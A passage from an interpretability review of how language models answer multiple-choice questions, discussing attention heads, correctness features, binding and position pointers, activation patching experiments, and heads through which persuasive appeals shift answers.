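The 8-billion-parameter model gains most on HellaSwag, where a middle-layer head ranks the options far better than the final output does. Part of the gain may come from choosing the head using questions with known answers. Such gaps are common but not universal, as the larger model's answer letters were slightly better than its best head on both datasets in the table.

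When Tulchinskii and colleagues set the contributions of all such heads in Llama 3.1 8B to zero, the model's accuracy fell almost to chance. They also removed equal numbers of random heads for comparison, and concluded that the selected heads play a causal role in the model's output.

These results show that some heads favour the correct option, but an option can score highly for two reasons. Its tokens may already encode that it is correct, and the query at the final position may match that information. Or the tokens may only describe the option, and the query may describe what the question asks for. In the metal example, the key after "copper" could represent "correct" and match a query for the correct option, or it could represent "metal" and match a query for a metal. Copper would get the highest score in both cases.

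Kamath and colleagues found the first kind of match in Haiku. Wong and colleagues found evidence that other models also mark the options, since they could use linear probes to read each option's correctness from the end of its line, without using the final position. The scores in *Listening to the Wise Few* are compatible with either kind of match. In prompts where the question comes last, only the second kind is possible.

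### When the question follows the options

The LessWrong post *“Correct Answer Features” Cannot Explain Multiple Choice Capabilities* argues that correctness signals on the options can't fully explain how models answer multiple-choice questions. Its main example is a prompt that puts the question last, so the model reads every option before it reaches the question. Any model that answers such prompts reliably must evaluate the options after reading the question.

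The argument is sound for such prompts. Direct scoring remains possible in the post's other case, the rock-paper-scissors question. When the model reads the second hand, it has the question and both hands available. It could mark the second hand as right or wrong, and later attention heads could choose the first whenever the second is marked wrong. A signal on one option would be enough, although the first option would have no score of its own.

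Other choices between options are easier to reconcile with separate scores. *LLMs May Perform MCQA by Selecting the Least Incorrect Option* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues) suggests that models may choose the least wrong option, even when none is clearly right. Separate scores are enough for this, since an option that scores −1 will get the most attention if the others score −2 and −3. In the rock-paper-scissors case, by contrast, whether one option is right depends on the other.

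The post also reports an experiment with Llama models. Its author wrote each prompt in two orders, with the question either before or after the four options. The questions came from four sources: ARC-Easy, single-digit addition, definitions with a choice of words, and a task that asks which option is a given word. For a closer look, the author picked three combinations of model and task with at least 90% accuracy in both orders:

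- Llama 3.1 70B Instruct on ARC-Easy
- Llama 3.2 3B Instruct on definitions
- Llama 3.2 3B on finding the given word

The author then measured how much each attention head directly contributes to the correct answer, using a method similar to that of Lieberum and colleagues. For each order, this gave a list of the heads that together account for 80% of the direct effect. The two lists were nearly identical in all three cases. The top heads were the same and ranked the same, and very few heads appeared in only one list.

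The author concludes that the models use similar mechanisms whether the question or the options come first. Since correct-answer features can't determine the answer when the options come first, they probably aren't the main mechanism when the question comes first either. This would be a serious problem for the idea that models score options directly, because it would apply to ordinary prompts as well as unusual ones.

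But the lists contain only heads that write directly to the output. These heads could be the same in both orders even if they receive information from different places. For example, a late head that raises the logit of whichever letter the model has selected would appear in both lists, whether the selection came from a correct-answer feature on copper or from a later comparison between copper and the question. The author acknowledges this limitation and notes that a correct-answer mechanism might work through indirect effects or use the same heads.

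Later research on Haiku makes this possibility more plausible. In *HeadVis*, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) examined how a head that selects multiple-choice answers behaves across ordinary text. None of the examples where the head was most active were multiple-choice questions. In the examples they analysed, the head copied content from a position that the model had marked as relevant, but the mark depended on the task. In a multiple-choice question, it was a correct-answer feature, while entirely different features were active in a sentiment classification task and in a dialogue.

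The head's weights help explain how this works. The features that mark relevant content point in nearly unrelated directions in the residual stream, but the head converts them into keys that point in similar directions, so it responds to them in much the same way. Luger and colleagues looked at only a handful of examples and aren't fully convinced that the head has a single function. Still, their findings show that one head can respond to different upstream signals, which a list of head names wouldn't reveal. They didn't test prompts with the options first, so it is unclear which signal such a head would use there.

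The Llama experiment is also limited because it compared heads only in cases where both orders gave high accuracy. A model that depended on correct-answer features would tend to do badly with the question last, so it would be left out of the comparison. The word-finding task is also a poor test because, as in the colour-copying task, only the right option matches a word elsewhere in the prompt. The ARC-Easy case is more informative because it requires knowledge.

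The accuracies suggest that the order of the question and options can matter a lot. When the question came last, Llama 3.1 8B fell from 91.6% to 55.2% on one set of questions, and Llama 3.1 70B Instruct fell from 80.8% to 44.4% on one set. The post describes the usual drop as fairly small, which doesn't fit these cases. Accuracy sometimes rose instead, as when Llama 3.1 8B Instruct went from 41.8% to 74.8% on one set. We would expect a drop if a model normally judges the options as it reads them, but an unfamiliar format could also cause one.

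In *Lost in the Prompt Order*, Ok and Lee provide stronger evidence that option tokens benefit from earlier information. They moved the context, such as a passage the question is about, rather than the question itself. Across a wide range of models and datasets, accuracy was more than 14 percentage points higher when the context came before the question and options than when it came after them. They attribute the difference mainly to the fact that tokens can't draw on later ones, so the option tokens can't use context that follows them.

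This fits the direct-scoring account, since a model can't score an option properly without the relevant text. It also fits a model that only uses the passage to describe each option better and compares the options at the end. An experimenter could distinguish these explanations by finding correct-answer features in a model that handles both orders well and removing them from the option tokens. If the model normally relies on these features, accuracy should fall when the question comes first and stay about the same when it comes last.

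## Choosing an option before choosing its letter

On the assembly account, there should be a stage when the model has chosen an option but hasn't yet worked out its letter. Wong and colleagues looked for this stage in two models, Meta's Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which has 28 layers, and Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, which has 36. They read the models' internal vectors at several points between the first option and the open bracket before the answer. The questions were 2,365 four-option items from ARC-Easy and 100 colour questions that name no object.

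### Reading the choice at different points in the prompt

One set of probes read the line break at the end of each option and predicted whether that option was right. These probes did poorly in early layers, improved through the middle of the model and stayed accurate to the end. Probes trained only on ARC-Easy also worked on the colour questions. They gave the right colour the highest score of the four in every question, from layer 12 onwards in Llama and layer 20 onwards in Qwen.

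The vectors at the label tokens also contain information about earlier options. Wong and colleagues applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most, to these vectors in the colour questions. The vectors grouped by the label's place in the list and, within each group, by whether the previous option was correct, so the vector at C differs depending on whether B was correct. When the researchers shuffled the labels, Llama's groups still mostly followed the order of the list, but Qwen's changed a lot, which suggests that Qwen mixes a label's place in the list with its place in the alphabet.

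To find out when the model combines these judgments into one choice, Wong and colleagues trained a second kind of probe to identify the winning option among the four. They applied it to the line break after the last option and to each token of "Answer: (". At the line break, the probe could identify the winner in the middle layers, before the model had reached the word "Answer". At the answer tokens, its accuracy was low until the late layers, where it rose sharply. Accuracy at the line break fell again in later layers. They suggest this is because attention heads have by then copied the information to the answer tokens, so it no longer has to be stored at the line break.

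The researchers then tested the same probes on prompts with shuffled labels, which separate the winner's letter from its place in the list. They scored each probe against both:

| Where the probe reads | Winner's letter | Winner's place |
|---|---|---|
| Line break after the last option | Accuracy collapses at every layer | Accuracy stays high in the middle layers |
| Tokens just before the answer | Accuracy rises late, almost to its maximum | Accuracy collapses |

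The chosen option's position in the list can therefore be read right after the options, but its letter can be read only near the answer. The early signal must be a position, although Wong and colleagues describe it as a choice of content. The probe has only four possible outputs across more than two thousand questions, so it can't identify copper or any other particular text.

The letter's late appearance fits both accounts, since the model has to predict a letter at the bracket. The early signal is more informative because the line break after the last option holds information about all four options, which pure direct scoring doesn't require.

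### Correct answers and the model's own answers

It is unclear whether the probes predict the right answer or the answer the model is about to give. Wong and colleagues define the target as the correct option in one place and as the option the model will select in another. They don't report either model's accuracy on the questions or mention removing the ones a model got wrong.

If a model answers 90% of the questions correctly, the correct answer and the model's answer are the same on those 90%, so a probe's high accuracy doesn't show which of the two it follows. The difference matters because a probe that follows the correct answer shows that the model can tell which option is right, while one that follows the model's answer, including its mistakes, shows that the model has made a choice. In the study of harmful-purpose prompts in Claude 3.5 Haiku, the correct-answer feature usually stayed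 strongest on the right option when the model gave the wrong letter, so a model can tell which option is right and still answer with another.

Testing the early probe on questions that the model answers wrongly would show whether it reads the model's choice. If the probe predicts the option whose letter the model later gives, it reads a choice. If it predicts the correct option instead, something later must cause the mistake. Until someone runs this test, the early signal is best described as the position of the correct option, measured on questions that the models probably answer correctly most of the time.

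### Which signals change the answer

Wong and colleagues used activation patching to test whether the signals affect the output. They began with the correctness signal at the line ends. In one version of the experiment, the clean and corrupted prompts had the same texts but two of the labels had changed places. For the metal question, this would look as follows:

```
Clean prompt          Corrupted prompt
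(A) glass             (B) glass
(B) copper            (A) copper
(C) rubber            (C) rubber
(D) cotton            (D) cotton
```

The correct answer, copper, is B in the clean prompt and A in the corrupted one, where it has swapped labels with glass. The researchers copied the correctness signal for these two options from the clean run into the corrupted run, matching the options once by text and once by label. Matching by text copies each option's value onto the same option. Matching by label copies copper's value onto glass, since each is B in its own prompt, and glass's value onto copper.

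In the other version, the labels stayed in place and the texts moved. The table gives the average faithfulness, where 0 means no effect and 1 means full recovery of the clean answer's logit. The last two columns give the results when the researchers copied the whole vector at the line end instead of only the correctness signal.

| Model and change | Signal, matched by text | Signal, matched by label | Whole vector, by text | Whole vector, by label |
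|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, labels moved | −0.01 | 0.870 | 1.02 | 0.937 |
| Llama, texts moved | −0.281 | 0.747 | 0.702 | 0.178 |
| Qwen, labels moved | 0.047 | 0.450 | 0.760 | 0.717 |
| Qwen, texts moved | −0.003 | 0.380 | 0.713 | 0.910 |

Wong and colleagues conclude that the correctness signal is tied to the label because it works far better when matched by label. A simpler explanation is that matching by text barely changes the correctness values. Copper is right in both prompts, so its line should have a high value in both. Matching by text then replaces high values with high values and low values with low ones. The model's answer should therefore stay the same, and the score should be close to 0 whatever the signal does.

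Matching by label instead gives glass the high value and copper the low one. A model that picks the option with the highest value will now pick glass, which is labeled B in the corrupted prompt, so the logit of B rises even if the signal contains no information about labels. The same reasoning applies to the prompts with moved texts.

On this reading, the 0.870 is good evidence that correctness signals on the options help determine the answer, as the steering experiments on Haiku also suggested. The effect is clearly weaker in Qwen, perhaps because Qwen spreads the judgment over more than one direction. Wong and colleagues don't state the layer or the dataset behind these averages, so the difference between the models is harder to interpret. The score uses only the clean letter's logit, so it doesn't show how far the competing letter's logit fell.

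The results were very different when the researchers patched the winner signal, replacing the part of the vector that the four-way probe reads. The patch had almost no effect at the line break after the last option, where the winner's place is readable, or at the word "Answer". The effect began to grow at the colon and jumped at the open bracket, the last token before the answer, where faithfulness exceeded 1.

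For prompts with moved labels, the lack of an early effect is expected, because copper is the second option in both runs and the patch replaces "second" with "second". The prompts with moved texts are a better test because the winning option's place differs between runs. If the model relied on the early signal, changing it from "first" to "second" should have moved the answer to the second option's letter. It didn't, which weakens the claim that the model chooses an option at this point and later converts that choice into a letter. Wong and colleagues also say that the early signals don't determine the answer on their own.

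The model might compute the winner's place at the line break without using it much, because at the bracket it can still attend to all four options and their correctness signals, which the patch leaves unchanged. Or it might use the early choice but store it partly in directions that the probe doesn't read. The experiment can't distinguish these possibilities. Changing the early signal and the correctness signals, separately and together, would help show whether one acts as a backup for the other.

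### Binding IDs and ordering IDs

A model that has chosen copper still needs a record of which label goes with it. Research on how models store pairs of items from a text suggests two forms this record could take.

Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, gave models short texts that place each person in a country's capital, for example Alice in that of France and Bob in that of Thailand, and then asked which city Bob lives in. They propose that the model marks both members of a pair with the same abstract tag, called a binding ID. To answer a question about Bob, it finds Bob's tag and looks for the country with the matching tag. In their model, the vectors for a person $e$ and a country $a$ in pair number $k$ are simple sums:

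$$\Gamma_E(e,k) = f_E(e) + b_E(k), \qquad \Gamma_A(a,k) = f_A(a) + b_A(k).$$

The $f$ terms represent the person or country, and the $b$ terms are the tags. If this is right, an experimenter can change which country the model assigns to each person by changing only the tags. Feng and Steinhardt estimated the difference between the first and second tags from 500 examples, then swapped the tags on the two countries in LLaMA 30B. Accuracy, measured against the original text, fell from at least 99% to at most 3%. Swapping the tags on the people had the same effect. When they swapped both, the pairs matched again and accuracy returned to at least 97%. Random vectors of the same size had almost no effect.

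The tags encode more than a token's position in the text. When Feng and Steinhardt altered the model's position information so that the two people appeared to have swapped places, its answers barely changed. Tags also carried over between tasks. In texts with three pairs, tags from a task about fruit gave 80% accuracy on the capitals task, compared with 33% for guessing.

Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2024), in *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models*, asked what such a tag contains. Their texts listed seven objects, each in its own box. One text began with coffee in Box Z, a stone in Box M and a map in Box H. In the middle layers of Llama 2 7B, they found a direction along which the vectors for the boxes lie in list order. They call this information about order an ordering ID.

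Moving the vector for Box Z along this direction changed the model's answer about what the box contains. In one example, one step changed the answer from coffee to stone, two or three steps gave map, and six steps gave the last object in the list. Dai and colleagues explain that the steps don't match the list exactly because each place in the list covers a range of values along the direction, so a step can stay within one range or skip another.

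They also put filler words of different lengths in front of the list, which moved every token but left the order of the boxes unchanged. The direction followed the order and was almost unrelated to the token positions. It still followed the order when the text mentioned objects and boxes without saying that one was in the other. An ordering ID is mainly a place in a list, which the model can use to match items when each object has its own box. In a multiple-choice prompt, the model could use "second" to link copper to B in the same way.

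However, the one multiple-choice task in Feng and Steinhardt's paper worked differently. They put the options first, so that the model had to link each letter to its text before the question appeared. The options were "Positive" and "Negative", and the question was a film review to classify. LLaMA 30B couldn't handle this format, so they used Tulu 13B, a model further trained to follow instructions.

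The researchers took two prompts that differed only in which letter stood next to which word. From one prompt to the other, they copied the vectors at the end of each option, for the word piece "ative" and the space after it. If these vectors held only the token and an abstract tag such as "second", they would be the same in both prompts, and copying them would change nothing. But copying them was almost enough to make the model answer according to the other prompt, so they must contain the letter itself. Feng and Steinhardt call this direct binding.

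The whole-vector patches of Wong and colleagues support the same conclusion for ordinary prompts, where the question comes first. In their prompts with moved labels, matched by text, copper is the right answer and comes second in both runs, so its line differs only in the label. If the model took only "second" from this line and then looked up the letter at the label token, which the patch doesn't change, it would still answer A. Instead, the patch fully restored B in Llama, with a score of 1.02, and mostly restored it in Qwen. Both models seem to get much of their information about the letter from the end of the option's line.

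This makes the direct-scoring account more plausible, because a head that attends to the line with the strongest correctness signal can copy the letter from it. Assembly is still possible, since a model could first record "second" at the final position and then return to the second option's line for the letter.

### Testing for a pointer to the answer's place

*MIB* tests the hypothesis that the model uses the answer's position as a pointer to its letter. The test uses the swap from the metal example, in which copying in a state that holds "fourth" should make the model output D.

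The researchers tried two ways of copying. The simpler one replaces the whole vector. The other, distributed alignment search, uses training to look for a small set of directions, here 16, such that swapping only the part of the vector along them gives the predicted outputs. The table shows the percentage of swaps that gave the letter predicted from the answer's place, averaged over all layers, with the result for the best layer in brackets.

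| Questions and model | Whole vector | Learned directions |
|---|---|---|
| Colours, Gemma-2 2B | 44 (77) | 77 (93) |
| Colours, Llama-3.1 8B | 46 (68) | 77 (91) |
| Colours, Qwen-2.5 0.5B | 49 (99) | 78 (100) |
| ARC-Easy, Gemma-2 2B | 43 (74) | 76 (88) |
| ARC-Easy, Llama-3.1 8B | 47 (72) | 74 (84) |

The baseline for these percentages is about 33%, which a swap with no effect would score. The benchmark averages over three kinds of prompt pairs, in which the answer's place changes, the letters change, or both change. If only the letters change, the answer's place is the same in both prompts, so the hypothesis predicts the original letter and a swap with no effect counts as correct. A swap that carries only the letter also scores about 33%, because it succeeds only when the letters are the same in both prompts.

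The averages for whole vectors are not far above the baseline, as we would expect if only some layers hold the pointer, but the best layers are well above it. The learned directions come from a search for directions that produce the predicted outputs, so they might be ones the model doesn't normally use. Copying the whole vector involves no such training, yet in the best layer it still reached 72% and 74% on science questions.

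The experiment also separates the answer's place from its text. If the copied state held "copper", the model would match it to copper in its own prompt and give its original answer. The results mean that, in some middle layers, these models hold the answer's place in a form that affects the output. Some of the remaining failures could occur because the model uses the text instead on those prompts.

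In Gemma, the learned directions for the pointer worked in the middle layers at the label of the right option, and then at the last token of the prompt. *MIB* interprets this as evidence that the model first identifies the position of the right option and then uses it to fetch the letter. But the label comes before its option's text, so the model can't yet have identified the option as right at that point. The researchers knew the answer and chose that label for the swap. The label more likely holds an ordering ID, which the model stores for every option and passes on to later tokens, so the evidence for a pointer to the chosen answer comes from the last token.

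This result identifies a place in the list that changes the output when an experimenter changes it, which the early winner signal does not. It also suggests that the model chooses later, because the pointer at the last token forms once the model has reached the point where it must answer. The pointer therefore doesn't show that the model committed to an option as soon as it had read the list.

The benchmark does not show how the model computes the pointer. A head at the last token might attend to the option with the strongest correctness signal and copy "second" from it, and a later head might then use "second" to fetch B. In that case, the choice would depend on scores for the individual options, but the model would still need a separate step to find the label. No single study has traced this whole sequence. The patches to correctness signals and the pointer tests were also done on different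 models, and *MIB* considered only questions that the models answered correctly.

### Whether position alone is enough

With longer lists, a place in the list turns out to be an unreliable pointer. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, studied nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters on texts that list up to 20 groups of linked items. They describe three ways to retrieve an item and designed pairs of prompts in which each gives a different answer. One prompt reads:

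```
Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie, Tim loves tea.
What does Tim love?
```

In the other prompt, Ann is second in the list and loves pie, and the question is about Ann. The researchers copied the vector at the last token from that prompt into the first one. If the vector holds the position "second", the model should answer jam. If it holds the name Ann, which the researchers call the lexical mechanism, the model should look up Ann in the first prompt and answer ale. If it holds a pointer directly to the word "pie", the reflexive mechanism, the model should answer pie.

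The last case could be confused with copying a finished answer, so a further test used "cod", a word that doesn't occur in the first prompt, as the answer to the prompt it copied from. Copying the vector at the layer in question did not make the model answer "cod", but copying it one layer later did. The earlier vector must therefore have held a pointer that needs a matching word in the text.

With 20 groups, position alone determined the answer for groups at the beginning and end of the list. In the middle, it accounted for only about 20% of the model's behaviour. Many of the other answers came from groups close to the right position, as if the model knew only roughly where to look. The lexical and reflexive mechanisms are more precise and make up for this. Gur-Arieh and colleagues combined all three in a formula for the score of the item in group $i$:

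$$Y_i = w_{\text{pos}}\,\mathcal{N}(i \mid i_P, \sigma(i_P)^2) + w_{\text{lex}}[i_L]\,\mathbf{1}\{i = i_L\} + w_{\text{ref}}[i_R]\,\mathbf{1}\{i = i_R\}.$$

Here $i_P$, $i_L$ and $i_R$ are the groups that the three mechanisms point to, and the $w$ terms are learned weights. The positional term is a bell curve, so it also supports neighbouring groups, and the curve is wider in the middle of the list. The other two terms each support exactly one group.

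For Gemma-2 2B on one task, the formula's predictions had a similarity of 0.95 to the model's output probabilities, on a scale from 0 to 1. A version that used only an exact position scored 0.44, below the 0.50 for treating all groups as equally likely. Part of this failure comes from assuming that position is exact, since a version that used a bell curve for position, without the other two mechanisms, scored between 0.69 and 0.84, depending on which item in the group the question asked for.

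*Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* later found two of these signals inside single attention heads. The heads, in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Qwen3 4B Instruct, find the right box in a list of nine. They used separate sets of directions for a box's place in the list and for the object in it. Changing either signal in the keys moved some of the attention to another box, and changing both moved most of it.

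None of these experiments used multiple-choice questions, and four options is a short list. Earlier studies found that position explained the model's behaviour well in lists of two or three groups, and the pointer results for colours and science questions suggest that it still explains much of the behaviour with four options. Position probably isn't the only signal even with four, and it should become less reliable as the number of options grows.

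Because each option's label comes before its text, a model that has chosen copper by its text can't find B by searching the label tokens for one that holds information about copper. In the lists that Gur-Arieh and colleagues studied, models relied mainly on direct pointers when the wanted item came first in its group and position was unreliable. In multiple-choice prompts, a model could also use the end of the option's line, which can hold both the text and the letter. Swapping states between prompts with 10 or 20 options would show which of these methods a model uses when position is no longer precise enough.

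## Attention heads that carry the choice and fetch the letter

Lieberum and colleagues did the first large study of the attention heads that bring the answer to the final position. They found that some heads in Chinchilla read the text of the right option, and that later heads use the result to find its letter.

### The components that write the letter in Chinchilla

The study used six MMLU topics on which Chinchilla does well. Lieberum and colleagues used logit attribution on 128 prompts to rank every head and MLP by how much it directly raises the correct letter's logit relative to the other three. A few components have fairly large effects and thousands have tiny ones. The top 45 (32 heads and 13 MLPs) account for 80% of the total positive effect.

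To check that these 45 components matter as a group, the researchers copied their outputs from a run on one question into a run on another with a different correct letter. This recovered most of the model's normal accuracy, counting the first question's letter as correct. But when they patched the components one at a time on prompts where B was right, almost all of the 45 had a negative total effect. The researchers don't know why, but they suspect that other parts of the model compensate when one component changes.

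The heads fall into four rough groups according to where they attend from the final position:

| Kind of head | Where it attends |
|---|---|
| Correct letter | The label of the right option |
| Uniform | All four labels about equally |
| Single letter | Mostly one label, the same in every prompt |
| Amplification | The last few tokens of the prompt |

Lieberum and colleagues weighted each head's attention by the size of the value vector it copies, since a head can attend strongly to a token and copy almost nothing from it. They think the amplification heads strengthen information already present at the end of the prompt, but they infer this only from where these heads attend and how late in the model they appear.

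A head that always attends to B can't pick the right option by itself, because the model reads the label B before the text of that option. D is an exception, because by the time the model reads that label it has seen the other three options and could conclude by elimination that the fourth is right. Most of the 13 MLPs also strongly raise only one or two letters when those letters are correct. Much of Chinchilla's performance on these questions therefore comes from parts that deal with particular letters. The correct letter heads are the best candidates for a general method, and one of them, head 62 in layer 40 (L40 H62), has the largest direct effect of any head.

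### From the option's text to its label

In the metal question, a correct letter head attends to the label B, although the vector there can't contain the information that copper is right. To find out what makes the head attend to B, Lieberum and colleagues used path patching, which replaces one component's output only where another component uses it, here in the query of a correct letter head.

Head L24 H18, which had the clearest effect, attends from the final position to the last tokens of the correct option's text, as do L19 H51 and L26 H20. Lieberum and colleagues call such heads content gatherers. These heads sometimes divide their attention between several options, which may reflect uncertainty about the answer. Three more heads with strong effects attend mainly to the last two tokens of the prompt and may clean up or strengthen the information the content gatherers bring.

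For the metal question, the route would look like this:

1. A content gatherer attends to the end of "copper" and copies information from there to the open bracket.
2. This information enters the query of a correct letter head, which then attends to the label B.
3. The correct letter head copies the identity of that token and raises the logit of B.

The third step relies on information that a large number of MLPs, mostly after layer 15, have already added at the labels. This information identifies each label's letter in a form that the correct letter heads can copy. The MLPs add it in the same way whether or not the option is right, so it does not indicate which option is correct.

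This is good evidence for a separate labelling step, as the assembly account predicts. It doesn't show how the content gatherers pick copper. Lieberum and colleagues speculate that these heads' query is a compressed version of the question, which matches the most similar option text. A correct-answer feature on "copper" would also attract these heads, so the choice could still depend on scores for the individual options.

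A head could also find the right label without a content gatherer. The vector at each label can record whether the right answer has already appeared. A head could ignore every label that comes after the right answer and, among the rest, attend most to the one with the most wrong options before it. In the metal question, C and D come after copper. Of A and B, only B has a wrong option before it, so the head would attend to B. Lieberum and colleagues think L30 H45 may do something like this.

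They also found evidence that the correct letter heads don't. They split each query $q$ and key $k$ into its average over many prompts, $\bar q$ and $\bar k$, and the remainder, $q_\delta$ and $k_\delta$. The product that determines attention then has four parts:

$$q \cdot k = \bar q \cdot \bar k + q_\delta \cdot \bar k + \bar q \cdot k_\delta + q_\delta \cdot k_\delta .$$

A head that worked by elimination could use the same query in every prompt, and the third part would pick out the right label. In the correct letter heads, only the fourth part picked it out, so their query has to change with the answer. Earlier components must therefore have already supplied the choice.

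### The "Nth item" code

Lieberum and colleagues collected queries and keys from 1,024 prompts to find out how the query represents the choice. They applied singular value decomposition, which finds the directions that account for most of the variation in a set of vectors. Three directions captured 65% to 80% of the variation, and keeping only these three left the heads' attention as effective as before.

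In this small space, the keys at A, B, C and D form four tight clusters at the corners of a tetrahedron, a pyramid with four triangular faces. When B is right, the query points towards B's corner. The queries are more spread out than the keys, and the researchers suggest this reflects the model's uncertainty about the answer.

Four points always fit into three dimensions, whether they stand for letters, places in a list or anything else, so we can't tell what the code means from the fact that three dimensions are enough. But the points form a tetrahedron, in which no corner lies between two others. This differs from the ordering direction that Dai and colleagues found for boxes, where "second" lies between "first" and "third" on a line.

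Lieberum and colleagues guessed that the code means "Nth item in a list". They wrote a short program for what a correct letter head does on this reading, which amounts to:

```
places = place in the list of each label       (keys)
chosen = place of the right answer             (query)
target = the label whose place matches chosen
letter = identity of the token at target       (value)
raise the logit of letter
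```

If the answer is copper, `chosen` is "second", the label in the second position is B, and the head raises the logit of B. This is the position pointer that *MIB* later tested in other models. If the program is accurate, the head should work equally well with any labels, because it uses the letter only after it has found the right position.

### Where the code fails

The researchers tested the prediction by changing the prompts. Replacing the line breaks between options with periods or semicolons made little difference, as did removing the introductory sentence. Attention also transferred well between the two prompts in each test even though their lengths differed, so the code isn't a location in the prompt such as "the 110th token".

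The three-dimensional code worked less well when the options had new labels. With random capitals such as O, E, B and P, it recovered only a third to a half of the loss, measured as the negative log-probability of the correct letter. Full recovery would mean that the code worked as well as the model's own attention. A code for a label's place alone should have recovered almost all of the loss, since O is still the first label, while one that depended entirely on the letters A to D should have recovered almost none. Lieberum and colleagues conclude that the code has a general part and a part specific to the usual letters.

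They also suggest a simpler explanation, that the model has seen few lists with unusual letters and so represents positions in them more weakly. The vectors are consistent with this. With random letters, queries and keys point in roughly the same directions as before but are shorter. The attention score scales with the product of their lengths, so halving both would cut it to a quarter.

Chinchilla did poorly when the options were labelled 1 to 4, even without any intervention, and its correct letter heads paid almost no attention to the numbers. The information to be copied seemed intact at the number tokens, so the heads probably failed to find the label. This test is slightly less controlled than the others because the researchers also had to change the punctuation and the wording at the end of the prompt.

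Newer models cope better with numbers but show a similar pattern. Rosenthal, Schmidt and colleagues (2025), in *Unexplored flaws in multiple-choice VQA make benchmarking unreliable*, studied models that answer questions about images. They picked out heads that attend strongly to labels and measured the gap between the two labels with the most attention. A large gap means that the heads clearly favour one label. These are the averages on V*Bench, a set of questions about high-resolution images:

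| Labels | Attention gap | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Lowercase letters | 0.651 | 80.1% |
| Uppercase letters | 0.648 | 79.6% |
| Names of Greek letters | 0.620 | 76.7% |
| Numbers | 0.543 | 75.5% |
| Roman numerals | 0.499 | 74.3% |

Few tests label their options "alpha" and "beta", yet these labels did better than numbers, so familiarity can't be the whole explanation. The table covers only five sets of labels and includes no intervention on the heads, so it can't show that the smaller gap causes the lower accuracy.

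Labeling the options with random letters and numbers can show whether a place code exists, but it can't isolate the part of the code tied to the letter B. Shuffling the labels A to D among the options would isolate that part. Nanda, a co-author of the Chinchilla paper, mentions this test in a summary on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, but the paper's list of changed prompts doesn't include it. Nanda calls the "Nth item" feature "pretty messy" and guesses that such features are messy in models of every size.

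### Decision heads in four open models

Lieberum and colleagues studied the content gatherers only briefly. *HOW LLMs Are Persuaded* (Sun, Kong and colleagues, 2026) gives a much fuller account of heads that read the options. The paper examines what changes inside Llama 3 8B, Gemma 3 12B, OLMo 2 7B and Qwen3 4B when a misleading argument makes them abandon a correct answer.

The main dataset has 489 factual questions with four options. Each question has nine short appeals for the same wrong option: three based on logic, three on credibility and three on emotion. The appeal comes after the question and before the options. A clean version of the prompt has a neutral sentence instead of the appeal. Among questions that a model answered correctly in the clean version, the appeals led to a wrong answer in 34% of cases for Gemma and 63% for OLMo, with the other two models in between.

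Sun and colleagues took cases where the appeal had worked and restored one component at a time to its clean state. Restoring almost any component made little difference. In Llama, restoring the output of L17H24 (head 24 in layer 17) raised the probability of the correct option by 47.28 percentage points on average, while restoring the next best head raised it by 12.00 points. They call the strongest heads decision heads. Gemma and OLMo have one each, and Qwen has two.

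To separate where a head attends from what it copies, the researchers restored only the attention pattern over the list of options and kept the values from the persuaded run. The table shows the gain in the correct option's probability, in percentage points.

| Model and head | Whole output restored | Attention only |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, L17H24 | 47.28 | 42.10 |
| Gemma 3 12B, L29H11 | 65.72 | 56.87 |
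| OLMo 2 7B, L18H19 | 36.42 | 27.05 |
| Qwen3 4B, L24H29 | 28.36 | 19.93 |
| Qwen3 4B, L24H31 | 36.10 | 28.16 |

Attention alone accounts for 70% to 89% of the gain, so persuasion works on these heads mainly by changing which option they attend to. Qwen's two heads show that one head can mask the importance of another. Restoring both whole outputs together in a separate run produced a gain of 79.69 points, more than the sum of the two individual gains.

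The first three principal components of L17H24's output explain 84.54% of its variance, and the fourth explains only 1.88%. In these three dimensions, the outputs gather near the corners of a tetrahedron, one for each option. The residual stream just before the head shows little of this structure in the same dimensions. Restoring only the part of the head's output in these three dimensions recovered as much of the correct option's probability as restoring all of it, while restoring the rest had almost no effect.

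When an appeal succeeds, the output jumps from the corner of the correct option to the corner of the option the appeal promotes. Sun and colleagues take this as evidence that persuasion causes a switch rather than a gradual loss of confidence. The switch probably looks cleaner than it is, because they kept only prompts where the model's top answer led by at least 10 percentage points both with and without the appeal, which leaves out the closest cases.

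### One number for each option

Sun and colleagues then asked what makes a decision head attend to one option over another. A head's attention scores normally depend on many combinations of query and key directions. The researchers looked for a single pair of directions, $u_q$ and $u_k$, that could reproduce most of the pattern. With position adjustments left out, the attention score of token $j$ becomes

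$$s_j \approx (u_q^\top r_q)\,(u_q^\top W_{QK}\,u_k)\,(u_k^\top r_j),$$

where $r_q$ is the residual stream at the final position, $r_j$ is the residual stream at token $j$, and $W_{QK}$ contains the head's weights for queries and keys. The first two factors are the same for every option, and their product is positive. The ranking of the options therefore depends only on the last factor, which Sun and colleagues call the option-routing feature.

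Suppose, with invented numbers, that the first two factors multiply to 2. If the feature is 3 on copper, 1 on glass and 0.5 on each of the others, the scores are 6, 2, 1 and 1, and copper gets 97% of the attention among the options. If an appeal then raises the feature to 4 on glass and leaves it at 3 on copper, glass scores 8 and gets 88% of the attention.

The formula is an approximation. On new questions, about three quarters of the tokens it ranks in the top three are also in the head's real top three. To test whether the feature controls the answer, the researchers removed it from all the keys and added it back at the end of one option, trying each of the four options in turn. When they added eight standard deviations, Llama chose that option in 56% of cases, Gemma in 76%, OLMo in 88% and Qwen in 90%. Random directions gave about 25%, the rate expected if the change had no effect on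 the choice. Eight standard deviations is a very large change, so the result shows that the feature can control the choice but not how much it normally does. Because the researchers fitted the directions on other questions, the result also shows that the signal isn't tied to the content of a particular question.

This helps answer whether a high attention score reflects a mark on the option or a match between its content and the question, which the scores of Tulchinskii and colleagues left open. If the heads only matched content, the important direction would change from question to question. But one direction on the keys works across all these questions, which favours a general signal of which option to choose. The direct-scoring account requires an internal score of this sort, and there is now causal evidence for one from four model families.

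The option-routing feature reflects what the model is about to choose more than which option is correct, because an appeal can raise the score on a wrong option. Haiku's correct-answer feature, by contrast, usually stayed strongest on the right option in the harmful-purpose prompts.

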